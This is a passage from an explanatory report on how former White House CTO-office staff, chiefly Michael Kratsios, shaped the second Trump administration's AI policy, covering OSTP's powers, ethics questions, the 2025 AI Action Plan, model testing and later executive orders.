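# Former US Chief Technology Officer staff in the second Trump administration's AI policy

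## The Chief Technology Officer's office and the people who came back

The US Chief Technology Officer (CTO) is a White House official who works on technology policy. During Donald Trump's first term, from 2017 to 2021, the CTO and a small staff led the administration's work on artificial intelligence, and several of them returned to government in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the first-term CTO, now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which includes the CTO, and is also the president's science adviser. Lynne Parker, the former deputy CTO, returned for about seven months as a senior OSTP official. Trump nominated Ethan Klein, another member of the first-term staff, to be CTO.

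Their return matters because OSTP helps write the second Trump administration's AI policy. When the Senate confirmed Kratsios, Axios reported that he would lead the country's science and technology agenda and that his office had until mid-July 2025 to produce an AI "action plan". Kratsios and his colleagues had drafted the first term's AI principles, so their work since then can be judged against those principles.

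### What the three posts can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976 as part of the Executive Office of the President. Under its statute, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, the president appoints a director and may appoint up to four associate directors, all with the Senate's consent. The director's main duties are to advise the president on the scientific and technical aspects of national problems, evaluate the federal research effort, help the Office of Management and Budget review agencies' planned research spending, and help the president coordinate the agencies' research programs. OSTP runs the National Science and Technology Council, the committee system through which the science agencies align their policies.

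All of this is advice and coordination. The statute gives the director no power to write binding rules for AI companies and no control over any agency's budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) recorded support among some scientists for giving the director more authority in the budget process. When senators asked Kratsios whether he would oppose the firing of government AI experts, he replied in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) that OSTP "does not have hiring power over government agencies". Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs that committee, has since proposed an AI "sandbox" that would give the OSTP director a new kind of power, to waive federal regulations. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, raised the idea with Klein in a second set of *Democratic Questions for the Record*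 (2025).

OSTP is also small, and its size depends on the president's interest in it. Senator Brian Schatz noted in his written questions to Kratsios that the office reportedly had 135 staff under the previous administration, 35 in July 2017, and 58 by April 2019. More than half of the first-term staff were on loan from agencies or held fellowships or similar temporary appointments. Kratsios defended the practice as essential on a limited budget.

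The CTO ranks one level below the OSTP director. President Barack Obama created the post in 2009, and in January 2017 Congress wrote it into the OSTP statute, which now lets the president designate one of the associate directors as CTO. The Senate votes on the appointment of associate directors but not on the CTO designation. Associate directors do the work the director assigns them, so the CTO has no separate legal powers. Aneesh Chopra, Todd Park and Megan Smith held the post under Obama, and Kratsios was the fourth CTO. President Joe Biden never filled the post permanently.

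The science adviser's formal title is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. The post needs no Senate vote, as Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* explained, so a president can fill it on the first day in office. Some presidents have given it to the OSTP director and some have not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. Kratsios holds both posts, so he is a member of the president's own staff and also runs an office with statutory duties.

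The science adviser also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel made up mostly of outside experts. The White House's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* of 23 January 2025, the order in which Trump re-established the council, made the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto the other co-chair. Trump had created that post for the investor David Sacks. The council has up to 24 members, and it too can only advise.

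### Kratsios's career and confirmation

Kratsios came to technology policy from finance. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), the printed record of his hearing, includes the full job history he gave. After a politics degree at Princeton and a year as an analyst at Barclays, he joined Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of the technology investor Peter Thiel, in 2010. He became its chief compliance officer and later its chief financial officer. From 2014 to 2017 he was a principal and chief of staff at Thiel Capital.

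Michael Kratsios entered the White House in 2017 as deputy CTO. Trump had not yet chosen an OSTP director, so Kratsios served as the office's de facto head, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Michael Kratsios to lead White House tech office*. The meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier took over as director in January 2019. Trump nominated Kratsios for CTO that March, and the Senate approved him in August by unanimous consent, a fast-track procedure that works only if no senator objects, according to Next TV's *Senate Confirms New Trump Administration CTO*.

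In July 2020 Kratsios took on a second job as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. He told the Senate that he had overseen a $60 billion research budget there and managed the Pentagon's laboratories. No OSTP post comes with that kind of direct control over programs and money.

Kratsios left government in January 2021 and joined Scale AI, a San Francisco company, as managing director in March. The *Wall Street Journal* announced him that May as head of strategy. Scale AI's chief executive was its co-founder Alexandr Wang, though some profiles have said that Kratsios ran the company. Kratsios also held a fellowship at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI and sat on the board of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In October 2023 he testified to a House panel about managing the risks of AI.

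In late 2024 Kratsios worked on technology policy for Trump's transition team. On 22 December Trump named him as the next OSTP director and science adviser, and the nomination reached the Senate a month later. The committee held its hearing on 25 February 2025. In written questions afterward, Democrats asked about AI more than about any other subject, and Kratsios answered many of Senator Edward Markey's questions by pointing to the AI action plan, which the administration had not yet written. Democrats also asked about the administration's cuts to science. Cantwell asked whether a reported plan to shrink the National Science Foundation by two-thirds would help American leadership in technology. Kratsios answered that the administration had not yet made a budget request. He promised to work with the budget office and Congress but did not commit to protecting the foundation's funding.

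The Senate confirmed Kratsios on 25 March by 74 votes to 25. Twenty Democrats and one independent joined every Republican, according to Zhang (2025), *Senate Confirms Leaders for NIH and OSTP*. Cantwell, who voted for him, said she believed he was committed to the national quantum research program and to the investments in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. On the same day, the Senate confirmed Jay Bhattacharya to lead the National Institutes of Health by 53 to 47, strictly along party lines, so the margin for Kratsios was a sign of real cross-party support. He also had industry support. In the congratulations collected in the White House's *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director*, the head of the Consumer Technology Association said the group had led a coalition effort for the nomination.

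### Scale AI and the conflict-of-interest question

Scale AI sells the labeled data that AI developers use to train their models. Independent contractors, whom Scale calls contributors, do much of the work of reviewing and tagging text, images and other material. Scale's customers have included Google, Meta, OpenAI, General Motors and the US military, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks officials' ties to industry.

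Scale was already doing federal business while Kratsios worked there, and FedScoop described it as a defense contractor when he was nominated. Ithildin's *Michael Kratsios*, an anonymous online dossier, puts its federal defense portfolio at $183.7 million during his tenure, but that figure is at best a rough indication. Scale's lobbying spending is better documented. The Revolving Door Project counts $340,000 in 2021, $1.17 million in 2022 and $860,000 in each of the next two years, much of it aimed at AI provisions in the annual defense bill. Kratsios answered "None" to a question on the Senate committee's form about his own activities over a ten-year period to influence legislation or public policy.

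Kratsios left Scale with vested stock options worth between $1 million and $5 million and shares in the same range, according to the disclosure he filed as a nominee, which ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios* reproduces. He had also received $751,000 in salary and bonus from the company. He reported bitcoin worth between $100,000 and $250,000 and a smaller amount of ethereum. His wife worked for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and held some of its stock.

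Kratsios told the Senate that he would divest the Scale equity and options and the cryptocurrency if confirmed, and that he would follow the recusal terms in his ethics agreement. The later filings fit that promise. Kratsios (2026), in *Public Financial Disclosure Report*, a form that he signed in June and the Office of Government Ethics certified in July, listed no Scale shares or options and no cryptocurrency. His wife's Coinbase stock had gone from the list too, though she still drew a salary there. What he kept from Scale was a retirement account invested in an index fund and a health savings account, neither of which gains if Scale prospers. Neither filing gives a date for the sale of the Scale stake. (The forms are careless about dates elsewhere: Kratsios variously gave January 2021, January 2024 and January 2025 for the end of his job at Scale, and only the last fits the rest of his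 record.)

Klein had also worked at Scale AI, and Klein's ethics agreement (U.S. Office of Government Ethics, 2025) shows how recusal normally works for such an appointee. For one year after resigning from Scale, Klein may not take part in any "particular matter involving specific parties" in which the company is a party, unless an ethics official authorizes it. This would cover a contract with Scale or a lawsuit against it, but not a national AI strategy, which has no specific parties. If the same rule applied to Kratsios, who left Scale in January 2025, his year ended in January 2026.

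The critics' best argument concerns this gap between contracts and general policy. A plan to speed up federal use of AI can help every company that sells AI services to the government, including Scale, and recusal from party-specific matters would not stop a former Scale executive from writing it. The Revolving Door Project adds that the Defense Department awarded Scale seven contracts in the second term, worth $12.3 million in total.

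Divestment resolves most of this concern, because an official who has sold his stake earns nothing from the company's later growth, whatever policy he writes. The timing of the sale matters because Kratsios was already science adviser in January 2025 and the AI Action Plan came out in July. Klein had 90 days from confirmation to certify that he had complied with his ethics agreement. On the same timetable, Kratsios's certificate would have been due in late June, a month before the plan. The Pentagon awards the contracts, and OSTP has no say in its purchasing. The Revolving Door Project does not allege that Kratsios was involved in any of the seven. A subtler worry remains that four years at an AI supplier shape an official's outlook and acquaintances. Ethics rules do not cover such influence, and a disclosure form could not confirm it or rule it out.

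Cantwell asked Kratsios about Scale's labor practices. She cited a 2023 *Washington Post* investigation of late, canceled and below-minimum payments to workers in the Philippines, lawsuits in the United States, and complaints that whistleblowers had brought to her office. Kratsios replied that he had not worked on the part of the business that dealt with contributors. He also disclosed that he was a defendant in a proposed class action filed against a former employer in December 2024 over California labor law and the status of independent contractors. Cantwell still voted for him.

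### Parker, and the colleagues from elsewhere

Parker is a computer scientist who holds a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made her career at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. She spent four years at OSTP during the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, serving as deputy CTO and as the first director of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI research. In December 2024 Trump chose her as executive director of PCAST and counselor to the OSTP director. By August 2025 she was principal deputy director of OSTP, second only to Kratsios.

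On 11 August 2025, less than three weeks after the AI Action Plan appeared, Parker announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving government. According to MeriTalk, she wrote that she had returned only to help the office "hit the ground running" and was now going back to retirement in Tennessee. Nothing in her account suggests a disagreement over policy, and the timing fits her stated goal.

Several of the best-known figures in Trump's AI policy have no background in the CTO's office. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor and former adviser to Elon Musk, joined the White House as an AI adviser and left in 2026, as NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* reported. Dean Ball, a policy scholar, joined OSTP only in 2025 and had left by the time Parker announced her departure, according to FedScoop.

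Sacks also served on different ethical terms from Kratsios, who had promised to sell holdings. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the White House gave Sacks a waiver in March 2025 that let him keep some of his, on the ground that they were a small share of his wealth. The two men's relative rank was unclear from the start. Techyes (2024) reported in December 2024 that Trump's new technology team, including Kratsios, would report to Sacks, but a month later Trump's order on PCAST made the two men co-chairs.

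## Ending the Biden order and writing the AI Action Plan

Trump had already revoked the Biden administration's main AI policy, Executive Order 14110, when he made Sacks and Kratsios co-chairs of his advisory council on 23 January 2025. Biden had signed it in October 2023. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes Biden's order as a broad set of safety, security and civil-rights requirements. The order's best-known provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization. It required companies that trained very large models, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, to report to the government on their safety tests and on how they protected the models from theft.

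Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January, his first day back in office. Counsel Stack, a legal database, traces the revocation to section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, the 59th entry in a list of Biden-era actions that Trump canceled together. Later accounts often credit the wrong order. Trump himself wrote in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had revoked his predecessor's policy under Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, but that order already refers to the Biden order as revoked.

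### Who was behind the revocation

Most of the evidence suggests that the CTO office alumni did not bring about the repeal of the Biden order, although they returned to the White House at the same time. The Republican Party promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, when Kratsios was still at Scale AI. Trump repealed the order nine weeks before the Senate confirmed Kratsios.

Kratsios may still have helped with the revocation. Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024) reported that he was helping to lead technology policy during the transition, and transition teams commonly prepare first-day orders. But it is not publicly known who proposed or drafted the AI entry. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the printed record of a September 2025 hearing, shows Cruz thanking Kratsios for his effort to reverse Biden's AI agenda, but Kratsios did not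 describe any role in the revocation. At most, the evidence suggests that he helped, as a transition adviser, to carry out a promise the party had already made.

His formal work began within days, though the public record does not show the exact day. Trump's order of 23 January gave the science adviser a leading role in AI policy. *Trump's new Executive Order on AI* (2025), published the next day, identified the adviser as Kratsios, who was then still a nominee for OSTP director.

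It is also unclear who formally ran OSTP until March. The Wikipedia article *Office of Science and Technology Policy* lists Kratsios as its head from 20 January but does not call him acting director. A White House memorandum from that month put associate directors first in the line of succession, followed by the chief of staff, the deputy directors and the general counsel. Parker was back in the office by then, and her later rank of principal deputy director would have put her in that line. In practice, Kratsios probably led the office as science adviser, much as he had led it in 2017 without the director's title.

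### The order of 23 January

The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14179, assigned two jobs to the science adviser, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the national security adviser. One was to review all the rules and guidance that agencies had issued under Biden's order, which its revocation had not cancelled, and identify any that might obstruct American AI dominance. The agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind them. Where that took time, the science adviser and the agency heads had to offer every exemption the law allowed. Trump also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI, in coordination with the science adviser.

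Kratsios therefore had a documented assignment to dismantle the Biden policy, though no evidence connects him to the revocation itself. His work on that assignment is harder to trace because the order did not require anyone to publish the review's results.

The order also required an action plan within 180 days. Trump again assigned the work to Kratsios and Sacks together, but under the order the science adviser and the national security adviser, without Sacks, would choose which agencies to consult.

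### Drafting the plan

OSTP took the lead on the plan on "day two or three" of the administration, according to Dean Ball, the policy scholar who became the plan's main drafter. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from shortly after he left government, Ball linked the assignment to Kratsios's political savvy. The assignment gave OSTP, which has little formal power, some leverage, because whoever "holds the pen" on a government document decides what to do when agencies ask for incompatible changes.

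In February 2025 OSTP and the National Science Foundation asked the public what the plan should contain. They received more than 10,000 comments by the March deadline, according to a White House count cited by the House Science Committee (2026). Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable, the News/Media Alliance and several think tanks among the respondents. Zhang reported that some technology organizations asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing office, and to give it testing powers in law. Others wanted tighter enforcement of limits on chip exports to China.

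Ball found the comments very uneven in value, but a few were extremely useful to him, especially those on electricity for data centers. Groups representing dairy farmers raised questions he had never considered, though he did not find enough firm ideas to write a section on agriculture.

Dean Ball joined OSTP only in mid-April, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He had a first draft by the end of April or early May and worked through it with agencies until July, according to a *Scaling Laws* podcast recorded on his last day in the job (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He told Statecraft that the spring draft was about 75 percent similar to the published plan, and that he had done most of the research before he entered government.

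Ball also designed the process for getting agencies to agree on the plan. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, whereas a White House office normally circulates the whole document for every agency to comment on. By his count, this created 20 to 40 small negotiations at once. He wanted to limit leaks and stop officials from commenting on subjects outside their field. White House offices saw the full text about a month before publication, and the agencies saw it at the very end. He also used AI to simulate objections that agencies might raise.

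In late May, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, reorganized the National Security Council, and much of its AI work passed to OSTP. Ball thought this made OSTP stronger inside the White House but somewhat weaker in dealing with the departments, since it could no longer rely on the council's influence.

So Ball, who wrote most of the plan, was not one of the CTO office alumni. Kratsios led OSTP, brought Ball into it and shared formal responsibility for the plan. On the day of publication, Ball's post *America's AI Action Plan* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, named Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as the plan's authors. *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (Steakin, 2025) attributed it to Sacks and OSTP. In his statement in the White House (2025) announcement, Sacks stressed the interests of workers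 and the danger of "Orwellian uses of AI". It is not public which passages of the plan he or Kratsios changed.

Parker's role is the hardest to establish. MeriTalk reported that her farewell post listed national initiatives on AI innovation and education among the office's achievements, but that does not show that she drafted the plan. Ball's account is also limited, because he was describing his own work and declined to reveal what colleagues had said in internal discussions.

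### What the plan contains

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House counted more than 90 federal actions in it. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, counted 103 in its audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

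These are recommendations, and Ball meant agencies to be able to carry them out with their existing money and legal powers. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's research center CSET, points out that this limits the plan to proposals within the federal government's existing reach. Trump gave some of the recommendations more force the same day by signing three executive orders, on data-center permits, AI exports and political bias in the AI that agencies buy.

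OSTP's own tasks were modest. The office was to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and to publish a new national strategy for AI research. It was also to work with other agencies to help build a financial market for computing power and set up a way for makers of synthetic DNA to warn one another about suspicious customers.

### Regulation, state laws and "woke AI"

The plan's most disputed passage on regulation concerned the states. The text, which CNAS (2025) published with notes, recommends that the federal government withhold AI-related funding from states with "burdensome AI regulations" but not interfere with "prudent" state laws. At the September hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked who would decide which laws were prudent. Kratsios said the secretaries of the funding agencies would. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose money over its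 laws against sexual and political deepfakes, and Kratsios replied that he had no control over agency budgets.

In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Ball said that the passage had nothing to do with deepfake laws and was aimed mainly at the most heavily regulatory state bills. That explanation narrows the policy considerably, but it came from a former official, and the plan itself contains no test for telling the two kinds of law apart.

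Kratsios went further than the plan when Cruz asked about pre-emption. He called a patchwork of state rules "anti-innovation" and argued that it favors large companies, which can afford the lawyers to comply with all of them. He also opposed a single broad federal AI law. He told Senator John Hickenlooper that the rules for a medical diagnostic tool and a self-driving car should differ, and that existing regulators should write them. Hickenlooper answered that some needs, such as letting people know when content comes from AI, apply in every sector. Kratsios agreed that research on identifying such content deserved funding, but he did not endorse a general rule.

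Two weeks later OSTP carried out its main deregulatory task, requesting comments on regulatory barriers to AI. *Advancing AI Action Plan, OSTP Seeks Comment on Regulatory Barriers* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, dates the request to 24 September and the deadline to 27 October. The notice was more moderate than much of the administration's rhetoric. OSTP (2025) wrote that complete deregulation could not deliver the benefits of AI, which required suitable policy frameworks. Kratsios had promised Senator Marsha Blackburn a summary of the obstructive rules. The Wilson Center treats the request as the start of the promised review and names no federal rule that agencies changed because of it.

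The order on "woke AI" lets agencies buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and leaves the budget office to define the details. Kratsios described this as leverage, since most developers want federal customers. Markey called it extortion and said the vague wording let the administration punish companies whose chatbots did not lean conservative.

Three Democrats used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to test the policy. Agencies were already using Grok despite its record of antisemitic output. Markey read out a post in which Grok said xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. Kratsios accepted that the purchasing restrictions would apply to models that were not truth-seeking and accurate, once the budget office had defined those terms, but he would not say that Grok was such a model. Democrats had asked for even-handed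 enforcement, but he committed only to carrying out the order.

### Model testing and open-weight models

The administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The plan kept CAISI and expanded its role, so the organizations that had asked for its survival got part of what they wanted. CAISI was to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. *2025 AI Action Plan*, the copy of the plan in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, also calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk.

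LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the plan's attention to weapons risks, its role for CAISI and its support for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, also highlighted the passage on biological and chemical threats. The important difference from the Biden order is that developers no longer had to report their test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements gave the government access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not include every leading developer or provide for public transparency.

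Kratsios told Hickenlooper that people rush to ask what to test models for when nobody yet knows how to test them well. He called the science of evaluation his top priority for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. When Cantwell asked in writing whether he would support putting CAISI into law, he promised to work with her on legislation but did not say yes.

By August 2026 CAISI had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

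The plan also backed open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify the model. Kratsios told senators that the Biden administration had been very hesitant about these models and had wanted a handful of developers that it could control through federal standards. Publishing the parameters widens access and increases competition, but a developer cannot recall a model after someone finds a dangerous use for it. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open models inherently unsafe, while Nvidia and other companies have formed an alliance to support them.

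To help researchers work with such models, the plan called for cheaper and wider access to computing power. A federal program that shares computing resources has since reached more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Senator Tammy Baldwin said the administration's cuts contradicted this goal. The cuts, she said, included over $800 million in canceled National Science Foundation grants. Kratsios defended them in writing as a way to refocus on strategic priorities and said the president's 2026 budget request preserved funding for AI and quantum research.

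### Data centers and exports

One of the July orders required agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. It also revoked a second Biden AI order, signed six days before Biden left office, which had focused on building data centers on federal land. Ball wanted to emphasize federal sites less. He doubted that a shortage of land was holding construction back, and he expected people to resent the use of public land to benefit distant billionaires.

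Senators' complaints were mostly about water and electricity. Baldwin asked how faster permits under the Clean Water Act would protect the Great Lakes, and Kratsios pointed to the public comment period that any rule change would need. Markey cited an analysis in which data centers raise household electricity bills by as much as 25 percent over four years, and blamed the administration for blocking wind and solar projects. Kratsios said he did not know the study and that no administration had been more committed to increasing power generation and cutting energy costs, but he did not address the wind and solar projects.

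Progress on infrastructure has been slow. The Energy Department chose four federal sites, and two data-center projects, in Virginia and Ohio, joined a federal program for coordinating permits. The Wilson Center found no completed data centers, new power supply or shorter permit times that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed the difficulty of building infrastructure in the United States more than the administration.

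Kratsios's first-term experience shows most clearly in the plan's export policy. The plan and its accompanying order call for selling allies whole packages of American chips, models and applications. Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee that this was probably among the plan's most important actions. As CTO he had spent much of his time urging foreign technology ministers to avoid the Chinese telecom company Huawei, but struggled because the United States lacked a competitive alternative. He argued that the United States has one in AI and should establish it abroad before China can export chips in quantity. The Commerce Department runs the export program with support from OSTP. By late August 2026 the program had received 78 applications but had not publicly named any chosen packages, and the Wilson Center found no financing commitment for any package.

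### Carrying out the plan

The law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, reported that Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the policies within six to twelve months. Kratsios soon had to pursue that goal without Ball, the plan's main drafter, who announced his departure on the same day as Parker. Ball returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Kratsios had once been a board member. He said that he was better at writing a plan than at managing its execution, and that OSTP, which he estimated had 25 or 30 people when he left, would have to grow. If an agency stalled and OSTP could not persuade it to act, Ball suggested calling the White House chief of staff.

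Thirteen months after the plan's publication, the Wilson Center judged that the administration had completed 7 of its 103 recommendations, at least to the point of producing an official product such as a report or a new program. The administration had partly carried out 54 and was still working on 9. The center could not verify the other 33 from public information, and some of that work may be secret. Agencies did best on tasks they could finish by issuing a document or opening a program. The General Services Administration (GSA), for example, set up a system through which agencies can buy and use commercial AI, but congressional auditors found that the GSA and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

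OSTP's own results were mixed. It issued the request for comments on federal rules and coordinated the other agencies' work, as Kratsios told a House committee in January 2026. But the Wilson Center found no federal market for computing power and no OSTP system for DNA-synthesis companies to share warnings about suspicious customers.

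## The Chief Technology Officer post filled again, and who leads AI policy in 2026

The CTO post was vacant throughout Biden's term, and Trump's nominee, Ethan Klein, was still waiting for a hearing when the White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Senate confirmed Klein that December. Over the next year, Kratsios took on large new tasks in science policy, while other officials came to lead the government's work on the most advanced AI models.

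### Ethan Klein's path to the post

Klein is a nuclear engineer who has followed Kratsios from job to job. According to his *Senate Commerce Committee Nominee Questionnaire, 119th Congress*, he joined OSTP as a policy adviser in May 2017. He became a consultant to the office in August 2018, shortly before he started a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In September 2020, two months after Kratsios took over the Pentagon's research office, Klein began consulting there too. Both men joined Scale AI in March 2021. Klein was a "strategy intern" there for almost four years while he finished his doctorate and began a business degree at Stanford. He volunteered for Trump's transition team, returned to OSTP as a consultant in January 2025 and was nominated as CTO on 10 March. Given that history, he seems more likely to extend Kratsios's influence than to compete with him.

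Klein's first-term job covered several subjects, including AI. MeriTalk reported that he led the emerging technologies portfolio for Kratsios. Klein told the committee that he was a lead author of Executive Order 13859, the 2019 order on American leadership in AI. He also wrote the executive action that set up a pilot program for drones, and he helped draft an order on agricultural biotechnology. His doctoral research was on using portable neutron generators to analyze nuclear material.

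At his hearing on 17 September 2025, Klein described AI as a race that OSTP could help the country win. In his *Statement of Dr. Ethan A. Klein* (2025), he credited the office under Kratsios with writing the AI Action Plan and promised to keep carrying it out. He complained that debate about governing new technologies had "at times leaned too far toward restraint". He did not discuss the testing of advanced models or the fight over state AI laws, which were the hardest AI questions then facing the administration.

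Klein's written answers were a little more cautious. He accepted that new technologies carry "legitimate risks", but the policies he listed were all meant to promote them: faster development, less regulatory friction, more federal use and more exports. He thought the CTO's job requires an understanding of manufacturing, supply chains and how laboratory work becomes a product, and he did not see it as managing government computers or research programs. He also wanted OSTP to be involved in how agencies carry out policy as well as in coordinating their research, an ambitious aim for such a small office.

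The Senate committee scheduled its meeting on the nomination for 19 November, according to the unofficial tracker Congress.wiki (*Ethan Klein to Be Associate Director*). The full Senate confirmed Klein by 53 votes to 43 on 18 December 2025 (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2025). The *Digest* lists him only as an associate director of OSTP because senators do not vote on the CTO title. Kratsios had held the same position in the first term.

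The margin is almost no guide to senators' views of Klein himself, because they voted on him together with more than 90 other nominees, including ambassadors, US attorneys and the director of the Mint. Quiñones (2025) explained in *Senate approves another big package of nominees* that new Senate rules allowed such mass confirmations. The vote followed party lines, with four Democrats absent, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s chief technology officer Ethan Klein confirmed by Senate*. Kratsios had won 20 Democratic votes in March, but senators voted on him individually.

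There are few public records of Klein's work since then. CES's *Ethan Klein*, a speaker page for the Las Vegas electronics show, listed him for a session on technology policy on 8 January 2026. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Ethan Klein*, a profile on the site of a federal fund for upgrading agencies' computer systems, lists his fields as AI, quantum technology, nuclear energy and biotechnology. Neither page connects him with a particular decision on AI. He may well have contributed to OSTP's work out of public view, as he did in the first term, but he has not become a public leader of AI policy.

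### Kratsios's tasks after the Action Plan

Kratsios's largest new task came in November 2025, when Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform for researchers. Trump made the energy secretary responsible for the department's part and gave Kratsios, as science adviser, general leadership of the mission, including coordinating other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council. The laboratories and most of the equipment belong to the Energy Department. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission, far more than anything in OSTP's own budget.

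In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump told Kratsios and Sacks to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws (Federal Register, 2025). The attorney general was to lead lawsuits against the states and only had to consult Kratsios. Kratsios was still the administration's witness on AI as a whole when he testified before a House subcommittee in January 2026. In the text of his testimony, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, he thanked the members for inviting him to discuss "the President's AI policies" (Kratsios, 2026).

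The government's attention then shifted to the hacking abilities of new models, especially Anthropic's Mythos. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, more than a week after canceling the release of an earlier version. The signed order was narrower and did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In the order's opening section, printed in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation".

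The order set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models." A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The canceled draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR noted another important change in the signed order, which added the secretary of commerce to the officials who must be consulted.

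These reviews take place within the Commerce Department, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), an Axios report on the administration's rival camps. Kratsios does not run them. The order also covers the defense of government computer systems. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the secretary of homeland security has a leading role in that defense, in consultation with the budget director and the national security adviser. If Kratsios has a role in the order, he probably advises the officials who carry it out.

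Kratsios's next assignment came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official communications. Trump signed it hours after nearly two dozen technology leaders had come to the White House for lunch, according to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Kratsios leads the one part of the order with possible legal consequences. As science adviser, he had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

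The task could matter if Congress takes it up, because several statutes depend on the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence. A broader or narrower definition could change which systems those statutes cover. For example, a definition that covered only the most powerful models would leave out most of the software that agencies now report as AI.

It is not clear whether Kratsios met the 28 November deadline. OSTP's list of releases on the White House website showed no definition in early December, and its newest entry was a technology agreement with Finland from 29 October. But Kratsios could have sent a draft to the president or to Congress without publishing it. The site had only partly adopted the new name. Its menu included "Lead the World in SI" as a priority but still had a link to AI.gov.

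### The officials who lead on advanced models

For the first year of the term, Kratsios's main partner and rival in AI policy was Sacks, his co-chair on the president's science council. Trump appointed the council's first members in March 2026, 14 months after re-establishing it (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). Krishnan left during 2026, and by October Sacks no longer had the AI portfolio, though Curi still counted him among the people shaping the administration's debate.

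Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were the important figures in the review of advanced models. Curi reported that both had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, which the government had by then used for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried more that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Curi did not mention Kratsios.

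Trump then created a new body to settle such disputes. On 4 October 2026 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The other officials named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, were:

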